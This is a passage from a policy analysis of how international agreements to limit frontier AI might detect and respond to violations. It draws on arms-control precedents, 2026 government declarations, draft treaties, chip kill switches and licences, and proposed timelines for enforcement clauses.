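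In all three cases that led to new agreements, the violator could easily restart what it had stopped, but this was also true in two of the other cases. Easy restart probably helps a cycle of violation and agreement continue more than it helps one begin. North Korea could offer the same concession twice because it kept its reactor and its scientists. The Soviet Union did not have that option because it could not quickly rebuild the Krasnoyarsk radar.

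The other conditions predict new agreements less well. Unequal stakes and a protector help to explain why penalties fail, but Russia and Syria had both advantages and their violations led to no new deal. A violator that is safe from serious penalties has little need to negotiate. Unclear evidence delays a response but doesn't determine its type. New agreements also followed violations that were openly declared, as when Hitler announced his rearmament and North Korea announced its nuclear test. The lack of an agreed response is so common that it can hardly distinguish the cases. Iran did face an agreed response, the snapback rule, and still signed a new memorandum nine months after UN sanctions returned.

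These ratings are judgements about seven cases with known outcomes, so they could easily be fitted to the results. South Korea, which is not in the table, provides a small check. The United States could withhold loans from it with little harm to itself, and South Korea cancelled its plutonium plant without starting a cycle. A better test would have analysts rate many more states, including those that gave up early, without knowing how each case ended.

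The list also omits the condition that both sides must still want an agreement after the violation. By 2019 Russia wanted to keep the missile that violated the INF Treaty, and the United States wanted to be free to match China's missiles, so neither had much reason to replace the treaty.

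## How draft AI agreements answer violations

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limited frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Governments had issued declarations and promised to keep talking, but had attached no penalties. Researchers had drafted agreements that would limit AI, and some of these drafts set out what happens after a violation.

### What governments have promised so far

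On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and four other organisations also signed, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). The developers promised to disclose known risks, let independent experts evaluate their systems, and create ways to interrupt them. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) adds that the signatories will strengthen warnings about serious incidents. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or system of sanctions. The US treasury secretary joined the meeting, but neither the United States nor China signed.

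Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks. He also repeated his call for negotiations on a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

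Britain wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their November 2027 summit (AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). Its four proposed principles cover human control, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use, but not how to respond if a government violates them.

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. After President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.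 Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, without details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). The day before, he had told an Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed any global regulation of the technology, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports, which is compatible with the guardrails if he wants an arrangement with China alone.

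The incident channel could become a place for consultation, like the old US-Soviet commissions. Public statements do not yet specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

The AI declarations are not treaties, but penalties are hard to attach to them mainly because they set no exact limits. The 2015 Iran deal was not a treaty either, yet it had a snapback rule, and its limits were exact enough for inspectors to tell when Iran had exceeded them.

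### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

The most detailed enforcement terms come from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. Their draft would stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can do so safely. It would:

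- ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed
- require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²²
- put every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities
- restrict research that would make AI more capable

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A suspected violation would go through three steps:

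1. A government notifies the state it suspects, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation.
2. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the Council helps to clarify the facts. It can call a challenge inspection, and the suspected state then has 24 hours to let inspectors in.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

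Protective Actions include cyberattacks, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Any party could take them on "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to. They must be "necessary and proportionate". Except in emergencies, they must also come after milder measures such as sanctions. The attacker must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and it may not use the action to annex territory or change a government. The Council reviews each action, and the other parties promise not to retaliate against a justified one.

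Scher and colleagues therefore belong mainly to the penalties school, although their first step is the kind of clarification that Chayes and Chayes recommend. Extra monitoring and the surrender of chips also resemble the renegotiation-proof penalty, in which only the violator has to comply for a time. The draft does not specify which response follows which violation, or whether a second violation brings a heavier response, so the Council would have to decide each time.

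The terms would work much better against a small state than against the two leading powers. A challenge inspection requires consensus in the Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. Each would still have its own intelligence and the right to take Protective Actions. Enforcement between them would therefore depend on threats of sabotage or force, and on each keeping its promise not to retaliate, which a nuclear power might well break. States outside the agreement would not have made that promise.

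The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran, are not encouraging either. Inspectors lost access to important sites after both, and the same could happen under an agreement that depends on inspecting chips.

A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would remain subject to Protective Actions after leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond earlier treaties, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. Amendments need only the Council's consensus, so if one of the two powers broke a limit, the two could agree to loosen it and the other parties could not stop them.

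### An agency modelled on the IAEA

Other proposals borrow more from nuclear safeguards. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a global moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It notes that Guterres had supported an AI organisation like the IAEA.

An agency that followed the IAEA's procedure would both seek to correct violations and penalize them. It would also depend on the Security Council, where vetoes helped to delay sanctions on North Korea. This dependence would be a greater problem for an AI agency because it would have to check the United States and China, which both have vetoes, while the IAEA mainly checks states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

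### Chips that other states can switch off

In notes to their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues describe three ways to penalise a state through its AI hardware, though the draft itself includes none of them. "Mutual killswitches" would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chip clusters. Chips could have locks that disable them unless several states keep renewing a licence. States could also place important AI infrastructure in other countries, which could confiscate it if its owner left the agreement.

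A licence has a clear advantage over sanctions because it lapses unless the other states renew it, so they don't have to assemble a coalition to impose the penalty. The switches are less reliable than they look. If only the injured side had a switch, it could shut off the violator's chips and resume its own AI development, which would give it 5 a year in the payoffs used earlier instead of the 3 from mutual compliance. It would then have no reason to forgive, but it would also gain by using the switch against a state that had kept its promises.

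If both sides have switches, an accused state can retaliate whether or not it committed the violation, which leaves each side with a payoff of 1. The enforcer then loses 2 a year by using its switch, so it has a reason to forgive.

If several states must all approve a country's licence, any one of them can stop the country's chips without a violation, or threaten to do so to win concessions. Suppose four other states must approve the licence each year, and each has a 5% chance of refusing for reasons unrelated to any violation. The country's chips would stop in about 19% of years (1 − 0.95⁴). If the chips stopped only when at least three of the four refused, such stoppages would almost disappear, but a violator with two allies among the four could never lose its licence.

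### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe deterrence that needs no agreement. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance is met with preventive sabotage by rivals". The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think sabotage would be easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this position. They would combine this deterrence with keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors and strengthening their own country's economy and military.

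*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also suggests that this may happen by default. It describes escalation from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The threat alone might persuade governments to avoid provocative projects.

This approach relies on penalties more than the others do, since it has no provision for consultation or renegotiation. Without an agreed limit, each government decides for itself what counts as an aggressive bid, so a state that wants to avoid sabotage may not know where to stop. Iklé's objection to restoration also applies, because a state whose project is sabotaged may lose little more than what it spent, and may try again in secret.

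### Finke on relaxing and leaving a limit

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how a limit on AI might end. He supposes that the NATO countries and China have capped the computing power used to train an AI system, that some states with less capacity stay outside the agreement, and that the parties cannot switch off each other's chips. "Minor material factors" would then bind the great powers, but they would comply mainly because a violation would harm their reputation. Reputation matters most to a state that expects to gain from future trade, but Finke is unsure how much states with advanced AI would still need to trade with others.

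This assumption is cautious and probably realistic, but it leaves the agreement with little protection, since concern for its reputation did not stop Russia from violating the INF Treaty.

Finke examined earlier arms and environmental treaties, including the NPT, START and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none set out conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. He recommends a five-year agreement that creates a new organisation to propose such conditions for AI. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

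A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a state outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a party that gave notice when the outsider started building could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, he would not include a withdrawal clause.

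A four-month notice period favors the state that withdraws over those that remain. A great power that already has the chips needs no construction time and could start a larger training run as soon as the notice ended. In at least four of the 15 violations compared earlier, enforcers took more than four months to respond, and three of those four involved Moscow. The 12-month notice period in the superintelligence draft would give the remaining states more time, but only if the departing state waited for it to end.

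| Proposal | What follows a violation | Who decides | Closest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Nothing specified | Nobody | None |
| Scher and colleagues | Clarification, then monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions or force | Executive Council, or one state in the case of force | Penalties |
| Agency like the IAEA | Request to correct, finding, referral | Agency's board, then the Security Council | Repair, then penalties |
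| Chip switches or licences | Chips stop working | States that hold the keys | Penalties |
| Sabotage | Cyberattacks or strikes | Any rival | Penalties |
| Finke | Mainly loss of reputation, with terms reviewed after five years | The parties | Renegotiation |

None of these proposals relies mainly on inducements. Scher and colleagues suggest that security and access to AI infrastructure could persuade states to join, and that governments could pay researchers to stay out of banned work, as a centre founded in 1994 did with Soviet nuclear scientists. They propose no reward for a violator that returns to compliance.

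### How far AI meets the conditions for a cycle

| Condition | Does AI meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal stakes | Unclear | Depends on how dangerous each government thinks AI is |
| Costly penalties | Yes, between great powers | Trade losses and a risk of war |
| A protector | Yes | The United States and China have vetoes |
| Easy restart | Yes | Chips, trained models and knowledge remain |
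| Unclear evidence | Partly | Large data centres are visible, but research is easier to hide |
| No agreed response | Yes | Governments have not negotiated one |

In the historical cases, new agreements were most closely linked to two conditions, that penalties were costly to impose and that the violator could easily restart the banned activity. Both hold for AI when the violator is a great power. For example, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to improve tariff terms on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and an enforcer would put such trade at risk long before it considered force.

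Governments will want to keep their AI chips because the chips have many legitimate uses, and this would make it easy to restart AI development. Scher and colleagues accept that this could leave too little time to stop a state that broke out of the agreement. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. A trained model is even harder to deal with because its owner can copy the file and hide it. A new agreement could limit further training, but nobody could be sure that every copy of the forbidden model was gone.

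Evidence would also become less clear over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and could then escape monitoring. They therefore want to restrict research as well as computing power.

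The concentrated supply of chips makes agreements easier to enforce. A small state that depends on imported chips is about as exposed to outside pressure as South Korea was in 1975. Threatening to cut off chips would work less well against China, because the United States already restricts its access to advanced ones. Those restrictions cannot deter China from breaking a later agreement unless that agreement first lifts them. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy because it is building its own, though he thinks it is many years behind.

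A small state that violated the agreement would therefore probably face a penalty, while a violation by the United States or China would more likely lead to looser terms or end the agreement. Ending it is a serious possibility because the other power might welcome the chance to resume its own development, much as Washington wanted missiles that the INF Treaty banned. But if that power still feared superintelligence, matching the violation would increase the danger it had joined the agreement to avoid.

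### Why weapons precedents may mislead

Past cases of repeated violation may be a poor guide to the worst case, because a single violation could be enough to cause it. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, which would leave no time for another round of talks. Smaller violations, such as hiding chips or exceeding a training limit, would probably come first, and these are more like those in the historical cases.

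They also call the incentive to cheat "illusory", because they expect everybody to lose a race to superintelligence. If governments shared that belief, the gain from cheating (T) would be lower than the benefit of complying, and the agreement would hardly need penalties. None of the violators in the historical cases thought its own weapon would destroy it. But governments do not clearly share the belief; Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the technology was almost entirely good. Even if they did, fear may not be enough. Finke notes that Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or more, yet the test ban that followed allowed underground tests.

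Inspectors can count missiles, but an AI agreement would limit computing power, which is only a rough measure of what a system can do. Finke expects systems to keep improving under a fixed cap. A state could therefore keep to the limit and still end up with a dangerous system. Private companies also do most AI development, so some violations may happen because a government fails to control a company. The managerial approach would suit those cases better than it suited secret weapons programmes.

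Finke compares the economic side of AI to environmental protection, because limits on AI would mean giving up growth. If he is right, Downs's evidence linking demanding environmental agreements to stronger enforcement deserves more weight for AI agreements than it usually gets in arms control, since a cap on frontier AI would be very demanding.

The chip locks would give enforcers an advantage they lacked in the historical cases, where no weapons treaty let one party disable another's weapons remotely. If engineers can make locks that a determined government cannot remove, the poor record of penalties against great powers will be a less reliable guide to how penalties would work under an AI agreement. Scher and colleagues think a modest investment could make such methods available, but warn that owners could get around controls on chips whose location inspectors don't know.

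## Designing the response to violations in an AI agreement

Chip locks would give enforcers a new way to act, but governments would still have to agree on when to use them. The table applies the three views on violation to seven choices that negotiators of an AI agreement would face.

| Choice | Penalties | Repair and renegotiation | Inducements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds a violation | Any party, on its own evidence | A commission that includes the accused | The inspectors who certify each payment |
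| When penalties start | Automatically | After consultation fails | Payments stop until compliance resumes |
| Repeated violations | A heavier penalty each time | Help first, coercion for deliberate breaches | Later or smaller payments |
| Benefits | None before compliance | Technical help for states that need it | Regular payments for verified compliance |
| Amendment | Never in response to a breach | Whenever the terms stop working | When it makes compliance more valuable |
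| Regaining standing | After serving the penalty | On correcting the problem | Through a new series of payments |
| The party that owes benefits | Free to leave if the other side cheats | Subject to the same dispute procedure | Bound by deposits or advance funding |

### Who finds a violation, and by what vote

If findings require consensus, the accused state can block them or stay away from meetings. When the United States found Russia in noncompliance with New START in January 2023, the two countries had not met in the treaty's commission since October 2021, according to Wasil and colleagues. The IAEA's Board votes by majority, so it could report Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 despite Russian and Chinese opposition.

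Suppose an AI agreement has ten parties and the accused cannot vote. If the other nine need a two-thirds majority to find a violation, four friendly governments can block it. If inspectors make the finding and it stands unless two-thirds reject it, the violator needs six friendly governments to overturn it. The second rule makes allies less useful to a violator, but it gives inspectors a lot of power. Governments will accept it only if they trust the inspectors. UNSCOM became hard to revive once the press reported that American intelligence had used it to spy.

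*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests making refusal to cooperate with inspectors a violation in itself. This would avoid many arguments about proof, because inspectors would only have to show that a state had kept them out. However, a state with legitimate military secrets may also want to keep them out.

### Whether penalties start automatically

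Automatic penalties spare enforcers a new decision of the kind that divided the coalitions against Germany and Iraq. An AI agreement could apply such a penalty, known as a snapback, through the chip supply. Exporting parties would ship advanced chips only under three-month licences, and if a state was found in violation, its licences would lapse unless two-thirds of the other parties voted to renew them. The same rule could apply to remote access to data centres that the parties own jointly. Suspending that access would take effect at once, whereas a state cut off from new chips could still use the ones it already had.

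Russia and China refused to recognise the UN sanctions that returned in 2025, and some suppliers might also ignore a snapback that cut off a violator's chip supply. But enforcing it would require fewer governments to cooperate. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing them. To deter the violator's allies from helping it, the agreement could treat supplying a suspended state as a violation as serious as hiding chips.

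*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes revoking the licences that let chips run offline, and using chips that deactivate themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also describes a weaker design, in which the chips only verify compliance. Under that design, other states would retaliate against a violation by other means, probably including a matching breach.

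Automatic rules also punish mistakes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses this problem in a related setting, where key American assets would lock or degrade automatically if the United States launched a first strike. A powerful state may escape the penalty if a vote can stop it, but a false alarm could be disastrous if nothing can.

Even accurate tests can produce mostly false accusations when violations are rare. Suppose inspectors check 200 large data centres a year, two of which are breaking the rules. Their test catches 90% of violators but wrongly flags 2% of the other centres. On average, it would produce 1.8 correct alarms and about four false ones. If inspectors accused a centre only when a second, independent test with the same error rates also flagged it, about 95% of accusations would be correct, but they would catch only 81% of violators. A single alarm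 could therefore justify a short halt, but a penalty should wait until a second test confirms the violation. Baker and colleagues think states could develop six largely independent methods, ranging from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes, although the technical ones need much more research.

### How responses rise with gravity and repetition

A clause could fix the responses in advance, which Scher and colleagues' draft does not do:

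| Violation | First finding | Second within five years | Third within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or incomplete report | 30 days to correct it, with technical help | Extra inspections | Treated as hiding chips |
| Hidden chips or refused inspection | Chips move to a monitored site, with extra inspections | No new chips for one year | No new chips for two years |
| Forbidden training run | Run halted, model surrendered, no new chips for one year | No new chips or shared computing for two years, and half the deposit lost | No new chips or shared computing for three years, the whole deposit lost, and other parties may suspend their limits |

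The first responses to a violation mostly correct the problem and add inspections. Iraq's reaction to the 1998 bombing is a reason for caution about moderate penalties that cause harm without improving inspectors' access. Heavier penalties are easier to justify for repeated violations, because the violator can less plausibly claim to have misunderstood the rule.

A state might also commit several violations that each look ambiguous. If three unrelated incidents each have a 40% chance of being a violation, there is a 78% chance that at least one was. Baker and colleagues suggest a partial penalty in such cases, which discourages this tactic but sometimes punishes an innocent state.

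The deposit in the table would consist of AI chips that each party keeps in another country and uses remotely. Patell and Guest propose this as a form of escrow, in which a third party holds assets that the owner forfeits if it breaks a promise. Chips can stay in escrow indefinitely because the owner can still use them, whereas an owner that deposited money could wait to get it back and then break the promise. Patell and Guest warn that a deposit small enough for governments to accept may not deter a state that expects enormous gains from AI, and that a state with powerful AI might take its chips back by force.

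Forfeited chips could go to the compliant parties, with the largest share for those that lose most by enforcing the penalty, such as chip exporters. This would give enforcers a reason to keep the penalty in place. It would also give them a reason to accuse others of violations, so the inspectors who decide whether a violation occurred should not come from the states that would receive the chips.

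If a company begins a forbidden run without its government's knowledge, the clause could give that government ten days to stop the run, hand over the model and open the company's records. If the government did so, the violation would count as a lapse. But a government could use companies as cover, so a second forbidden run by any company in the same country should count against the state.

### How benefits are paid

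Suppose the other parties promise a state computing time worth $12 billion over three years for staying within the agreement's limits. If they provide $1 billion worth each quarter after inspectors confirm compliance, neither side can lose much more than one quarter's benefits when the other defaults.

Delivering aid in small instalments limits what the provider loses if the other side violates the agreement. Under the 2012 Leap Day deal with North Korea, for example, Washington cancelled the food aid before delivering any. Supporters of penalties could accept instalments more easily than a reactor or a large advance. The drawbacks are that instalments require frequent inspections and give the provider frequent chances to delay, as Congress did with North Korea's oil in 1998.

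### How terms change without rewarding a breach

The managerial school is right that some violations reveal a badly drawn limit. But when Britain rewrote Germany's naval limits in 1935, it legalised a breach already under way. One solution is to loosen limits only at scheduled reviews. A state with an unresolved finding against it could speak at the review but not vote, and any looser limit would apply to it only after it regained good standing. A state would then gain nothing by violating the agreement just before a review.

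Scher and colleagues propose a review every three years but recognise that this may be too slow. At the rate of progress they cite, after three years a developer would need only one twenty-seventh of the computing power to achieve the same ability. The parties must therefore be able to tighten limits between reviews, and they should not need consensus to do so. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia alone blocked updates to the export control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods.

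Scheduled dates also have drawbacks. Finke points out that developers who expect limits to end on a known date can spend the preceding months preparing larger projects, and that interested groups know when to lobby. A great power that cannot vote at a review may also leave the agreement.

### How a violator regains standing

Iraq had little reason to cooperate once it expected an American veto on sanctions relief. An AI agreement could instead end penalties once their term is over and inspectors certify that the violator has completed a list of steps, unless two-thirds of the other parties vote to continue the penalties. The steps could include surrendering the forbidden model, replacing the lost deposit and passing a year of inspections.

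Inspectors must be able to check every step on the list, so it should depend on things like the location and use of chips, even though this leaves some risk that a copy of the model survives. Earlier violations should still count towards the five-year total after a state regains its standing, because a violator could comply for a year and then start again.

### What binds the party that owes the benefits

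A promise of future benefits depends on the next government keeping it. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem, because a state's intentions can change with its leaders. The American withdrawal from the Iran deal is the clearest example. The state providing the benefits could reduce the problem by placing the next year's benefits in escrow. The escrow agent would release each instalment when inspectors certified compliance, without asking the provider again, and would give the recipient the rest if the provider left the agreement without cause.

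A party that stops providing benefits should also lose the right to start penalties. The United States still claimed that right after leaving the Iran deal, in a letter published by the United Nations (2020).

Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree today to give up as much sovereignty as these terms require, and they are not sure that it should.

### How fast the response must be

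The time available to respond to a violation depends partly on how long the forbidden training takes. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and methods.

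The two procedures below assume a 100-day run. In the first, governments must vote to impose a penalty, and in the second, the penalty starts unless they vote to stop it. The times allowed for an explanation come from the Chemical Weapons Convention and from Scher and colleagues' draft. The 30-day vote matches the snapback rule for Iran. The other figures are assumptions.

| Step | Vote needed to impose | Vote needed to stop |
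|---|---|---|
| Detection after the run starts | 30 days | 30 days |
| Explanation | 10 days | 5 days |
| Inspection and finding | 60 days | 10 days |
| Vote | 90 days | 30 days |
| Penalty takes effect | 60 days | 2 days |
| **Total** | **250 days** | **77 days** |

The first penalty arrives 150 days after the run ends. The second arrives 23 days before the run ends, but it would arrive a week after the end if detection took 60 days instead of 30.

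Both procedures are quick by historical standards. UN sanctions came 15 months after the noncompliance finding against Iran, a period in which a developer could complete four 100-day training runs. They came over 13 years after the finding against North Korea, enough time for almost 50 such runs.

Even a penalty on day 77 might not stop the run. Trade sanctions, lost voting rights and suspended chip deliveries can deter a violation, but they leave the installed chips running. Once training has started, only an interim halt can prevent the model from being finished. If inspectors could order a halt within three days of detection, the run would stop by day 33.

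To act that fast, inspectors would need authority to order a halt on credible evidence without a vote. They would also need staff at the site or a remote switch, and a way to seal saved copies of the partly trained model so that the developer couldn't finish training it elsewhere. Scher and colleagues' draft is a useful basis for this because it requires owners to power off chips whenever the agreement's technical body cannot get enough assurance about their use. Inspectors would not have to prove a violation first.

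The halt would cost a wrongly accused developer money, which is a reason to end it after 30 days unless inspectors find a violation. At $2 an hour, the rental price Baker and colleagues use for one Nvidia H100 chip, idling 100,000 chips for 30 days would cost $144 million. The parties could compensate the developer from a common fund.

The 30-day detection time is plausible for a declared data centre but optimistic for a hidden one. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major failure by the strongest nuclear verification systems, but an earlier IAEA system repeatedly missed undeclared sites. One remedy is to make hidden training very slow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of slowing a forbidden run by a factor of more than 100. If training methods did not improve, a 100-day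 run would then take over 27 years, so even a response as slow as the one to North Korea would be fast enough.

Deadlines that are short enough at first may also become too long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while the one behind secretly resumes. The violator starts six months behind and needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the violator needs only 8.6 months if it resumes after one year and 5.7 if it resumes after two. The 250-day procedure takes about 8.2 months, which is barely fast enough after one year and too slow after two. Gan's numbers are illustrative, but the problem will arise in any pause that lets computing power grow. The parties could shorten their deadlines over time or limit the production of new chips.

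### A third violation by a great power

Suppose a great power begins its third forbidden training run within five years. Inspectors find a violation, and only three of the nine other parties vote to reject the finding, so it stands. The inspectors order a halt, but the data centre is on the violator's territory, and the violator refuses to let them in. The run continues unless other states control locks on the chips.

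Ending chip deliveries would also do limited damage to China, which is building its own chips. If the United States were the violator, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to cut off a country they depend on for security. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent enforcement. The United States could resist enforcement in much the same way.

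The deposit is easier to take because it is already abroad. Suppose it consists of chips worth $20 billion and the violator sees a 50% chance of detection. Its expected loss is $10 billion, so the deposit alone would deter only a training run worth less than that to the violator. The clause required the violator to replace the half it lost after its second violation. Without that requirement, only $10 billion would remain on deposit, and the expected loss would be $5 billion. Governments that expect a decisive military advantage from AI would probably risk either amount.

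The clause also lets the other parties suspend their limits, but a rival may not want to. In Gan's example, a country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4, and expects half of that control if both countries race. Racing lowers its payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if only the violator develops AI and 40% if both do. Resuming development is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0, while waiting is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the compliant country resumes. If it thought a race had more than about a 53% chance of ending in catastrophe, waiting would be better and its threat to resume would not be credible. It could instead train only up to the level the violator had reached. That is less dangerous, but it is the mere restoration that Iklé considered a weak deterrent.

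A severe penalty may make the violator leave the agreement. With the payoffs used earlier, a state that would get 1 a year outside the agreement will accept a one-sided penalty of up to ten years, but a great power that expects 2 a year outside will accept no more than three. The clause therefore limits the penalty to three years. The violator should lose its deposit of chips whether it stays or leaves, since otherwise it could withdraw to keep them. If a state expects at least 3 a year outside, which is what it gets from mutual compliance, no penalty will keep it in. The others can then only offer it better terms, try to stop it by force or continue without it.
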